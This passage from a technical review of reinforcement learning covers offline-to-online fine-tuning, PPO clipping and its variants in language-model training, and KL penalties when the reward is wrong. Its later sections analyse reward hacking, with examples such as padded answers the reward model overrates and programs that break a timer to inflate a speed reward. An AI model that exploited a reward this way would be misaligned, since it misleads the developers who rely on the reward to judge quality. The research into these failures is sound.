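ANCHOR's advantage in early stability comes mainly from the kitchen and pen tasks. In the maze with "diverse" data, WSRL fell slightly less than ANCHOR. On the door task, every method's success rate fell to zero at some point. PORL, which keeps the policy but trains a new critic, started at 49% on average and fell by 47 points, as one would expect from the work of Wexler and colleagues.

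On the kitchen tasks, the KL penalty lasts for 160,000 steps, but the failure measure covers only the first 100,000. When measured over all 400,000 steps, ANCHOR's largest fall is 22 points instead of 3 on "mixed" data and 15 instead of 6 on "partial" data. The penalty may therefore have postponed part of the fall. The figure of 22 is uncertain because it comes from five runs and has a standard error of 11 points, but it is still well below the falls of the methods in the table.

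The comparison also favours ANCHOR because Cho and colleagues chose its settings separately for each task from up to 18 combinations, while most of the other methods kept existing settings. Moderate changes to β₀ and T made little difference, so tuning probably does not explain the whole lead. A more direct test on the "mixed" kitchen data compared runs with and without the KL penalty, with CQL's penalty fading in the same way in both. The early fall was 3 points with the KL penalty and 57 without it.

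Keeping βₜ constant also prevented much of the early fall, but could limit later improvement. Cho and colleagues also tried a reference that slowly follows the policy, adapted from a method called PROTO. On the pen task, the early fall was 46 points with PROTO and 14 with ANCHOR, but in the maze with "play" data it was 7 with PROTO and 11 with ANCHOR. PROTO also adds the penalty to the critic's target, so the moving reference may not explain these differences.

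### Weak starting policies

A penalty that preserves a policy's behaviour helps little if that behaviour is poor. When Cho and colleagues started from weaker policies on the pen task and the "mixed" kitchen task, ANCHOR and training without the KL penalty differed less in early failure.

On another kitchen task, where the starting policy almost never succeeded, ANCHOR matched the best competing methods. But Cho and colleagues had set β₀ to zero for that task, so the result is not evidence that anchoring helps. On a task where a robot hand moves an object to a target, every method's success rate stayed near zero.

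In a larger maze, ANCHOR ended below its starting level even with a KL penalty throughout all 400,000 steps. Keeping both the KL penalty and CQL's penalty at full strength did not significantly improve the final result. The maze gives a reward only at the goal, so the policy has to find better routes, and neither penalty helps it do that.

### What the two lemmas assume

Cho and colleagues' first lemma concerns the critic's average error. Let δ be the average KL divergence from the current policy to π_off, measured over the states that π_off visits. If true and estimated values never exceed M in size, moving from π_off to the current policy changes the critic's average error by at most

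2MC·√(δ/2).

The constant C limits how much a change in action probabilities can alter the share of time spent on each state and action. Cho and colleagues assume that such a constant exists near π_off, but the bound by Achiam and colleagues gives one for any policy, C = 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99. The critic's error can't exceed 2M, so with C = 200 the lemma adds no information once δ passes 0.00005. The lemma is useful only if C is much smaller. At C = 2 and δ = 0.01, for example, it limits the change in average error to 0.28M.

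The lemma also limits only the change in the error. If the critic is already wrong about the states π_off visits, staying close to π_off won't correct it. ANCHOR penalises divergence on live states without setting a firm limit, so it does not guarantee any particular δ on the states π_off visits, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

The second lemma adds up regret, the shortfall from the best policy's return, over T₁ rounds with the anchor and T₂ without it:

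total regret ≤ T₁Δ + [AC/(1 − γ)]·Σ√(δₜ/2) + R(T₂).

Here Δ is the shortfall of π_off, A is the largest absolute value of its advantages, and the sum covers the anchored rounds. Anchoring for 80,000 rounds adds 8,000 to the bound if Δ is 0.1 and 40,000 if Δ is 0.5. This is why a weak starting policy needs a shorter anchor.

The last term, R(T₂), is the regret after the anchor is removed. The lemma assumes a bound on this term, so it cannot rule out the collapse happening later. Cho and colleagues present both lemmas as an interpretation of anchoring, not as a guarantee that training succeeds.

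### When the environment changes

A distance limit can also stop a policy from adapting to a fault. Suppose a motor delivers only 70% of the commanded force and the robot needs a force of 0.7. The recorded command of 0.7 now produces 0.49, and the right command is 1.0. If the policy must stay within 0.1 of the recorded command, it can command at most 0.8, which produces 0.56.

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, state as a lemma that if good performance after the change requires actions outside the permitted distance, a method that enforces the limit cannot be expected to learn them from the original batch. The lemma follows almost directly from its assumption. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular fault requires such actions.

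Ayabe and colleagues trained policies with TD3+BC on expert data from three simulated robots. They then removed the imitation penalty and trained the policies live for a million steps, with or without faults that scaled the motor commands by up to 30%, or 50% for the Ant robot. The table gives D4RL scores. All columns except the first show performance under the most harmful faults that a search algorithm found.

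| Robot | Batch only, no faults | Batch only | Then live, no faults | Then live, with faults | Live from scratch, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 83.5 | 57.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 | 12.1 | 41.0 | 55.3 | 27.6 |
| Ant | 119.9 | −21.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 | 24.0 |

Live training helped most when it included the faults, and starting from the batch-trained policy was still valuable. On Hopper, the policy became more robust to faults, but its score without them fell from 111.1 to 84.3.

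When Ayabe and colleagues kept the imitation penalty during live training, the policies improved more slowly and finished slightly lower. The penalty hindered adaptation in these tests but did not prevent it. A large enough gain can outweigh TD3+BC's penalty, whereas the lemma concerns a fixed limit.

ANCHOR's penalty also fades to zero, but on a schedule that the user sets in advance, and Cho and colleagues did not test it in changing environments. They suggest adjusting the schedule in response to signals from live training. Ayabe and colleagues similarly adjusted the frequency of faults, raising it when the policy's score rose and lowering it when the score fell. After three million steps, the Hopper policy trained under this rule scored 97.5 without faults, compared with 76.5 when the frequency rose steadily regardless of performance. Under the most harmful faults, it scored 81.5 with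 the adaptive rule and 79.1 with the steady increase.

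## PPO's clipping in language-model training

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model in rounds. The model generates a batch of responses, the learner updates the model several times on that batch, and the updated model generates the next batch. From the second update onwards, the responses come from a slightly older policy than the one being updated, so each round contains a small fixed-batch problem. The most common safeguard is the clipping rule of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* applied to a fixed batch. Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017 as an alternative to TRPO's limit on KL divergence that needs less computation.

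### One round of PPO

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. The model generates responses to a set of prompts, and the learner stores the probability of each generated token. An automatic check or a learned reward model then scores the responses. The learner uses these scores to estimate an advantage A for each token, traditionally with a critic.

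Next come the updates. For each token, the learner computes the importance ratio r, its probability now divided by its probability when the model generated it. The learner maximises the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A).

The clip function leaves the probability ratio r unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and replaces it with the nearer limit outside that range. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. After several updates, the learner discards the batch and the new policy generates another.

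Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipped objective but does not use a critic. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the update.

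### Why clipping does not bring a policy back

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 and ε is 0.2. While the ratio r is below 1.2, the token's term in the objective is r, and its gradient raises the token's probability. Above 1.2, the term stays at 1.2 and its gradient is zero. The term has the same value at a ratio of 1.5 as at 1.2, so it does nothing to bring the ratio back down. With an advantage of −1, the gradient lowers the token's probability until r reaches 0.8 and is zero below that.

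The minimum in the formula matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If the ratio of a token with positive advantage has fallen to 0.7, clipping alone would fix the ratio at 0.8 and remove the gradient that could reverse the fall. Taking the minimum uses 0.7 instead and keeps the gradient. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that clipping without the minimum performed extremely badly.

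A single update can push a ratio outside the clipping range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so clipping does not change the first update. If that update raises a token's probability from 0.40 to 0.60, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.5.

Updates on other tokens can also push a ratio out. All tokens share the network's parameters, so raising one token's probability may raise another's, even if the other token's own gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough step moves a clipped ratio further out whenever

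A·⟨g, ∇r⟩ > 0.

Here g is the gradient of the whole objective and ∇r is the gradient of that token's ratio. Their inner product, ⟨g, ∇r⟩, is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, the condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

### Audits on robots and games

Researchers first measured these effects on simulated robots and video games. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, despite an upper limit of 1.2. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, and found that the largest ratio regularly exceeded the limit. But the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within 0.07, the bound they used for TRPO. The average change can be small even when some actions have large ratios, but the trust-region guarantee concerns the state where the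 policy changes most, not the average.

Other implementation details besides clipping also helped keep the average KL divergence small. Engstrom and colleagues compared standard PPO with a version that lacked nine such details, including rescaled rewards and a shrinking learning rate (which controls the size of each parameter change). Both versions used the same clipping rule, but the KL divergence tended to rise throughout training without the details, whereas with them it peaked halfway through and then fell. These details also affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did.

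*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Engstrom and colleagues also found that PPO without clipping performed indistinguishably from the full method. They chose the unclipped version's implementation details by grid search, so the result suggests that well-chosen details can replace clipping on these tasks. Clipping may still help when the details are chosen less well.

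Even when the ratio stays inside the clipping range, the policy can change a lot. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. If the new policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the ratio for the first action is 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that the same can happen with continuous actions.

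Truly PPO replaces the flat part of the objective with a slope that pulls the policy back, and applies it when the KL divergence, rather than the ratio, is too large. It reportedly learns faster than PPO and reaches better final performance. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020) argues that a pull-back slope based on the ratio may fail to converge when ratios are extreme. The slope's strength also needs tuning for each problem, with values from 0.02 to 0.3 in use.

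Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, connected the failure of clipping to a collapse in performance. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, with five runs per setting. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the tasks, and sooner when the learner made more passes over each batch. Before the collapse, more and more neurons in the policy network's last hidden layer stopped responding to the input. In the end the policy chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Around that point, the ratios below the clipping range fell far below 0.8.

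Clipping can fail to limit changes in an action's probability when the network represents states poorly. Suppose the network describes each state by a single number, 1 for state X and 2 for state Y, and the probability of an action is the logistic function of that number times one adjustable weight. At a weight of zero, the action has probability 0.5 in both states. If it has a positive advantage in both, clipping stops the updates from Y once the probability there reaches 0.60. But updates from X continue until the probability in X reaches 0.60, and by then the shared weight has raised the probability in Y to 0.69, which is 1.38 times its starting value. In a richer representation, X and Y would depend on partly different weights, so updates from one state would affect the other less.

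Moalla and colleagues tested this explanation by penalising changes in the hidden layer's inputs during each round. On two Atari games, the penalty reduced how far the ratios exceeded the limits, and performance no longer collapsed. This is better evidence than the timing alone because the experiment changed the suspected cause. However, the networks were small and lacked the normalisation layers that large language models have.

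### A ratio is not a distance

The probability ratio and the distance between policies differ much more in language models, because their vocabularies are so large that most tokens have tiny probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with two tokens. In the table, "stops" means that the rule sets a token's gradient to zero if the update would move the token's probability further in the direction it has already moved.

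| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Ratio range of 0.8 to 1.2 | stops | allows |
| Total variation limit of 0.15 | allows | stops |
| Total variation limit of 0.2 | allows | allows |
| KL limit of 0.05 | allows | stops |

The common token's probability changes by 19 times as much as the rare token's, but only the rare token's change triggers clipping. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token's probability can change by 20% of its old value before clipping applies, which is 0.198 for the common token and 0.00002 for the rare one.

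The paper's remedy, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), stops a token's update only if the update would move the token's ratio further from 1 and the distance between the old and new policies exceeds a limit. Computing the full distance at every position takes too much memory, so DPPO treats each choice as having two outcomes, the recorded token or any other token. The total variation distance is then the change in the recorded token's probability. This can understate the true distance because it misses shifts among the other tokens. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

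In most of the large experiments, the total variation limit was 0.2 and GRPO's ratio range was 0.8 to 1.27. If a token's probability falls by more than 0.2, its ratio also falls below 0.8, so at these settings the total variation version of DPPO blocks almost no updates that GRPO would allow. Its advantage over GRPO probably comes from loosening the limits on rare tokens rather than restraining common ones. The KL version, with a limit of 0.05, restrains common tokens more.

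A separate experiment supports this interpretation. When the researchers removed clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under the old policy, a small model learned considerably faster than with ordinary GRPO. Removing only the lower limit gave fast early progress, but performance later dropped as the model's choices became too uniform. Removing only the upper limit did not speed up learning significantly, and removing both worked best. The tokens clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often mark steps in an argument.

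The main comparison used five configurations, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters trained on about 13,000 maths problems. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO in all five, and GRPO collapsed in one. DPPO's inventors ran these tests themselves, but they also varied the thresholds on the 30-billion-parameter model, and every DPPO setting they tried beat every GRPO setting.

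### Which updates cause collapse

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also tested whether training needs a limit on how far the policy moves when the learning rate is only about one millionth. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a limit eventually collapsed, while DPPO reached near-perfect rewards.

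To find the harmful updates, researchers started with a method that does not limit how far the policy can change. They blocked only updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded response after that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them was enough to stabilise training, whereas waiting until the probability had fallen by 0.8 was not.

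This is strong evidence that training needs some limit, but weaker evidence against basing that limit on probability ratios. When a token's probability falls by at least 0.5, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is always 0.5 or less. Ordinary clipping would therefore block these updates too, provided the ratio is measured from the right policy.

Many training systems measure the policy's change from the wrong reference probabilities. They generate responses with one program and train the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. The systems often recompute the old probabilities with the training program and measure ratios from those. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, a method that did this collapsed, and so did DPPO when the researchers changed its reference in the same way. Measuring from the probabilities at generation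 avoids this recomputation and cuts the computation needed for training by about a quarter, according to the paper.

### One update per batch

If the learner makes only one update per batch, it computes the gradient while the policy is still the one that generated the data. Every ratio is therefore 1, and clipping has no effect. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested single-update training with a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. GRPO improved at first, then collapsed as the policy moved far from the original model. Although each update used fresh data, the policy could still move that far because only the learning rate and other optimiser settings limited the size of each update. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems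 also got sharply worse late in training.

The collapse took time to appear, so Zhang and colleagues ran these tests for 800 steps, while most of their others ran for 300 to 500. Shorter runs with more updates per batch are therefore weaker evidence of stability, even if they looked stable. Adding a small penalty on distance from the original model, with a coefficient of 0.001, did not prevent the collapse either, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. They did not try a larger coefficient in this setting.

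The training software recomputed the old probabilities, so the ratios were exactly 1. If the old probabilities had come from the software that generated the text, some ratios would have differed from 1 even before the first update. Clipping could then have acted on this numerical mismatch, but it still could not have limited the size of that update.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), ignores responses that the model already considers very likely. It leaves out any response whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 per token. The reasoning is that changing a probability p by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of at least about

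δ²/(2p(1 − p)).

For the same δ, this is 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. The formula does not give how far an update will move each probability, so it cannot by itself explain the collapse.

The experiments give more direct support. With one update per batch, LGPO stayed stable for all 800 steps. Leaving out the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit does not come just from training on less data. Leaving out only the likely responses with positive advantages also led to collapse. Like the test that blocked 0.5% of updates, this result suggests that penalties on tokens the model is confident about cause the collapse. A wrong answer may contain many correct steps, and GRPO penalises those as much as the incorrect ones.

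### Stale batches

A batch becomes stale when the learner makes many updates before generating a new batch. Zhang and colleagues split each batch into parts and made one update with each part. With 16 updates, the policy had already changed 15 times when the learner reached the last part. The table gives the rewards on Countdown.

| Method | Updates per batch | Peak reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
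| GRPO | 8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| LGPO | 8 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GRPO | 16 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| LGPO | 16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| LGPO with clipping | 16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

None of these runs collapsed. GRPO's reward was lower with 16 updates than with 8, even though the 16-update runs lasted 800 steps and the 8-update runs only 400. Adding clipping to LGPO lowered its final reward from 0.76 to 0.70, which suggests that clipping itself slows learning on stale data.

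Suppose each update raises the log-probability of a certain kind of well-rewarded token by 0.02. After ten updates, the ratio is 1.22 and clipping removes the token's gradient. If the batch is split into 16 parts, with one update per part, such tokens contribute nothing in the last six parts, even though the learner has not yet used those responses.

In the Atari and MuJoCo tests, by contrast, the learner went over the same batch several times. Moalla and colleagues found that extra passes made the collapse happen sooner, but that it happened with any number of passes if training lasted long enough. Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to deteriorate as well when batches are much more than 16 updates old. They recommend methods that penalise the KL divergence from the policy that generated the data or from a reference policy.

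### The case for keeping clipping

Clipping needs only two probabilities for each recorded token, and it keeps training stable in common settings. With two updates per batch, removing it made GRPO unstable within 300 steps. The importance ratio used for clipping also multiplies each token's gradient to correct for the age of the data, but removing that correction made little difference, so the ratio kept training stable through clipping.

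Replacing clipping also brought little improvement in some standard settings. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on maths problems with four updates per batch and tested them on four sets of exam questions. GRPO, which uses clipping, averaged 25.5% with one model and 33.0% with the other, while LGPO, which replaces it, averaged 26.0% and 34.0%. Neither method scored higher on every exam. LGPO had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 2.85 hours for one pass through the data compared with GRPO's 3.37.

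The effect of clipping depends on the size of the updates. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, reached a reward of 0.74 with clipping and 0.73 without it after 300 steps. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division in GRPO at least doubles every non-zero advantage. In the example with two right answers out of eight, it raises the advantage of a right answer from 0.75 to 1.73. But smaller updates may only delay a collapse, and 300 steps are too few to tell.

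The defence of clipping is therefore strongest when training makes only a few modest updates per batch and checks how far the policy has actually moved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tracking an approximate KL divergence during training, because it can reveal destructive changes that clipping did not prevent.

Such a check does not show whether the reward still measures quality. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* describes a chat model trained with DPPO on a learned reward. At step 150, it won 80.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the original model. By step 450, the learned reward had risen from 51 to 70, but the later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval.

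## The KL penalty when the reward is wrong

PPO's clipping is relative to a recent version of the policy, so over many rounds a model can drift towards whatever the reward favours, including responses it wrongly scores highly. To limit this drift, developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. They aim to keep the model's responses similar to those on which the reward was reasonably accurate.

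In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry rule, in which people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. If y₁'s reward is higher by 1, people prefer it 73% of the time. The policy generates new responses throughout training, but the comparisons are a fixed batch. As the responses change, the reward model has to extrapolate, much as a critic does for actions missing from the data.

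### The objective and its optimum

Treat a whole response y as one action. For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β·KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

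Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 89.9%, a good answer with probability 10% and a padded, repetitive answer with probability 0.1%. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the optimum for several values of β, with KL in nats.

| β | Good answer | Padded answer | Proxy reward | True quality | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
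| Reference | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.35 | 59% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.19 | 4.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 | 6.86 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy first moves towards the good answer. The padded answer takes over later because it starts out rare. True quality peaks near β = 0.35, but the proxy reward keeps rising as β falls further, so the peak can't be detected from the proxy reward.

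### DPO: the same target from a fixed batch

Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown β log Z cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy to minimise the average over the recorded comparisons of

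−log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. With unlimited comparisons covering every response, the minimum is the optimum derived above. DPO generates no responses during training, so it is batch learning in the full sense.

When there are few comparisons, the loss leaves much of the policy undetermined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with anything. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest for any policy that does the same, whether it splits all its probability between them or almost always gives the third.

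β also doesn't reliably limit how far the policy moves. Given a single comparison, DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. At β = 0.1, it is still falling after the odds of the preferred response over the other have grown by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. IPO, a variant of DPO, replaces the loss with (x − 1)², where x is the quantity inside σ. This loss is lowest at x = 1, where the odds have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for β = 0.1.

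### Quality that rises and then falls

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, is a fall in true quality while the proxy reward rises. Measuring it takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then used PPO to train language models from the GPT-3 series on a proxy's reward, while scoring the responses with the gold model.

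The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For PPO, the formula d(a − b ln d) fitted the gold scores well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, d(a − bd) fitted better. If the formulas hold at large enough KL divergences, the gold score under PPO returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Under best-of-n, it returns to that level at 4 times the peak value.

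Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. But both the rise and the fall took far more KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

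Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They tested this with one size of policy and one size of proxy. They also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

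If the result holds, the penalty affects where on the curve training ends but does not raise the curve. A developer could stop at the peak if they can measure true quality, but otherwise has to guess β. A different kind of remedy is to retrain the proxy on new comparisons. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run into k rounds and retraining the proxy before each would add b·d·ln k to the final gold score, provided the constants stay the same from round to round. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

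Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With weak penalties, the models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

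For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the DPO policy's implied reward had a clear relation to the quality of the summaries, so both were of little use for predicting the decline. The implied reward is β log(π/π_ref), and its accuracy is the share of recorded pairs it ranks correctly. Correcting for length, which DPO is known to exploit, changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

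### A cheap move towards a huge error

A wrong reward can also defeat the penalty at a very small KL divergence. Suppose a model writes programs, and the reward is how many times faster each one runs than an old version. One in a million of the reference model's programs breaks the timer and scores 10,000, although it is no faster. Moving 1% of the policy's probability onto such programs costs

0.01·ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.999999),

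or about 0.08 nats, and raises the average proxy reward by 100. Even at β = 10, the penalty is only 0.8.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. A reward X is heavy-tailed under the reference policy if extreme rewards become rare more slowly than exponentially, meaning that e^(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s > 0. If X also has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

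The proof raises the probability of a reward above some high level t to c/t and rescales everything else. This lifts the average reward by at least about c, since a probability of c/t moves to rewards above t. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t)·ln(1/P(X > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. If P(X > x) is 1/x³ and c is 10, the divergence is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, it stays at about 10 nats as t rises.

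The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and any distribution of texts can be produced by some policy. If true quality is light-tailed, its average under these policies stays close to the reference policy's, so it neither improves nor falls much. In the timer example, 99% of the programs are as good as before, so average quality barely falls unless the remaining 1% can do enormous damage. The KL limit still prevents a large drop from the baseline here, but a large rise in reward is not evidence of improvement.

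The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing with a fixed β. The formula for the optimum supports this. A heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite for every β, so no best policy exists. In the timer example, the reward has a maximum, so an optimum does exist, and at β = 10 it puts nearly all its probability on programs that break the timer.

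### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, so they had light tails. Its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama, because Llama gives that string a log-probability of about −1,340. The average reward would rise by only 0.026. In the timer example, the policy gains 100 in reward with a divergence of 0.08 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out strings that are easier to exploit.

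Bounded rewards, such as 0 or 1 for correctness or a judge's mark from 1 to 5, cannot have heavy tails. Strictly, neither can any reward for a model with a maximum response length, because the model has finitely many possible responses, but the largest rewards may still be extreme enough to have the same effect. The risk is greatest when the reward is a measured quantity with no natural upper limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would remove the tail, but the program would then receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping limit.

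Light tails are not enough for safety. In the padded-answer example, the penalty fails even though the highest reward is only 2. It also matters whether the error is independent of quality. If the reward is V + X, where V is the true quality and X is an independent error, then exp((V + X)/β) splits into a factor for V and a factor for X. True quality is therefore the same as with a perfect reward at the same β, and the error only adds to the KL. If V and X are both normal with the same spread, half the KL comes from the error, but quality keeps rising as β falls.

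Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall although reward models appear to have light tails. In one of their examples, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest rewards go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality approaches 0 as selection becomes stricter. The correct limit is 1, because the mediocre responses with quality near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high reward, but their conclusion that quality stops improving still holds.

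### What a chi-squared penalty changes

The KL divergence in the timer example is small because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. The policy has become 10,000 times as likely to break the timer, but the logarithm of this ratio is only 9.2. The chi-squared divergence, which CQL's penalty also contains, uses the ratio itself and is about 100 for the same change. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines the chi-squared divergence with a factor of ½, which gives 50.

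They argue that this divergence measures how far the accuracy of a reward model carries over from the reference policy to a new one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why:

average error under π ≤ √(C × average squared error under π_ref),

where C is the average of π/π_ref over the new policy's responses, or one plus twice Huang and colleagues' divergence. In the timer example, C is about 101 and the average squared error under the reference is 100, so the bound is about 100.5. The actual average error is 100.

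The two penalties also have very different optima. A KL penalty multiplies a response's baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward divided by β, while the factor for a chi-squared penalty grows only linearly. The table gives the probability of breaking the timer under each optimum, with the chi-squared penalty defined to include the factor of ½.

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
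|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.015% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.0011% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 0.0021% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.10% |

Halving β from 1,000 to 500 changes the optimal policy under the KL penalty from one that writes mostly honest programs to one that writes almost none. The optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty changes gradually, so a badly chosen β does less harm. But the chi-squared penalty, like CQL's, would suppress a brilliant program that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts as strongly as an equally rare dishonest one.

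Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line. Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's log z, where z = π/π_ref, with z + log z. The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty. They keep the logarithm because the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, which would make it impossible to recover the reward from the policy.

They prove that χPO, like the pessimistic methods for batch learning, competes with any policy that the data covers well. With n comparisons, rewards between 0 and R, and the best β for the policy in question, the shortfall is at most of the order of

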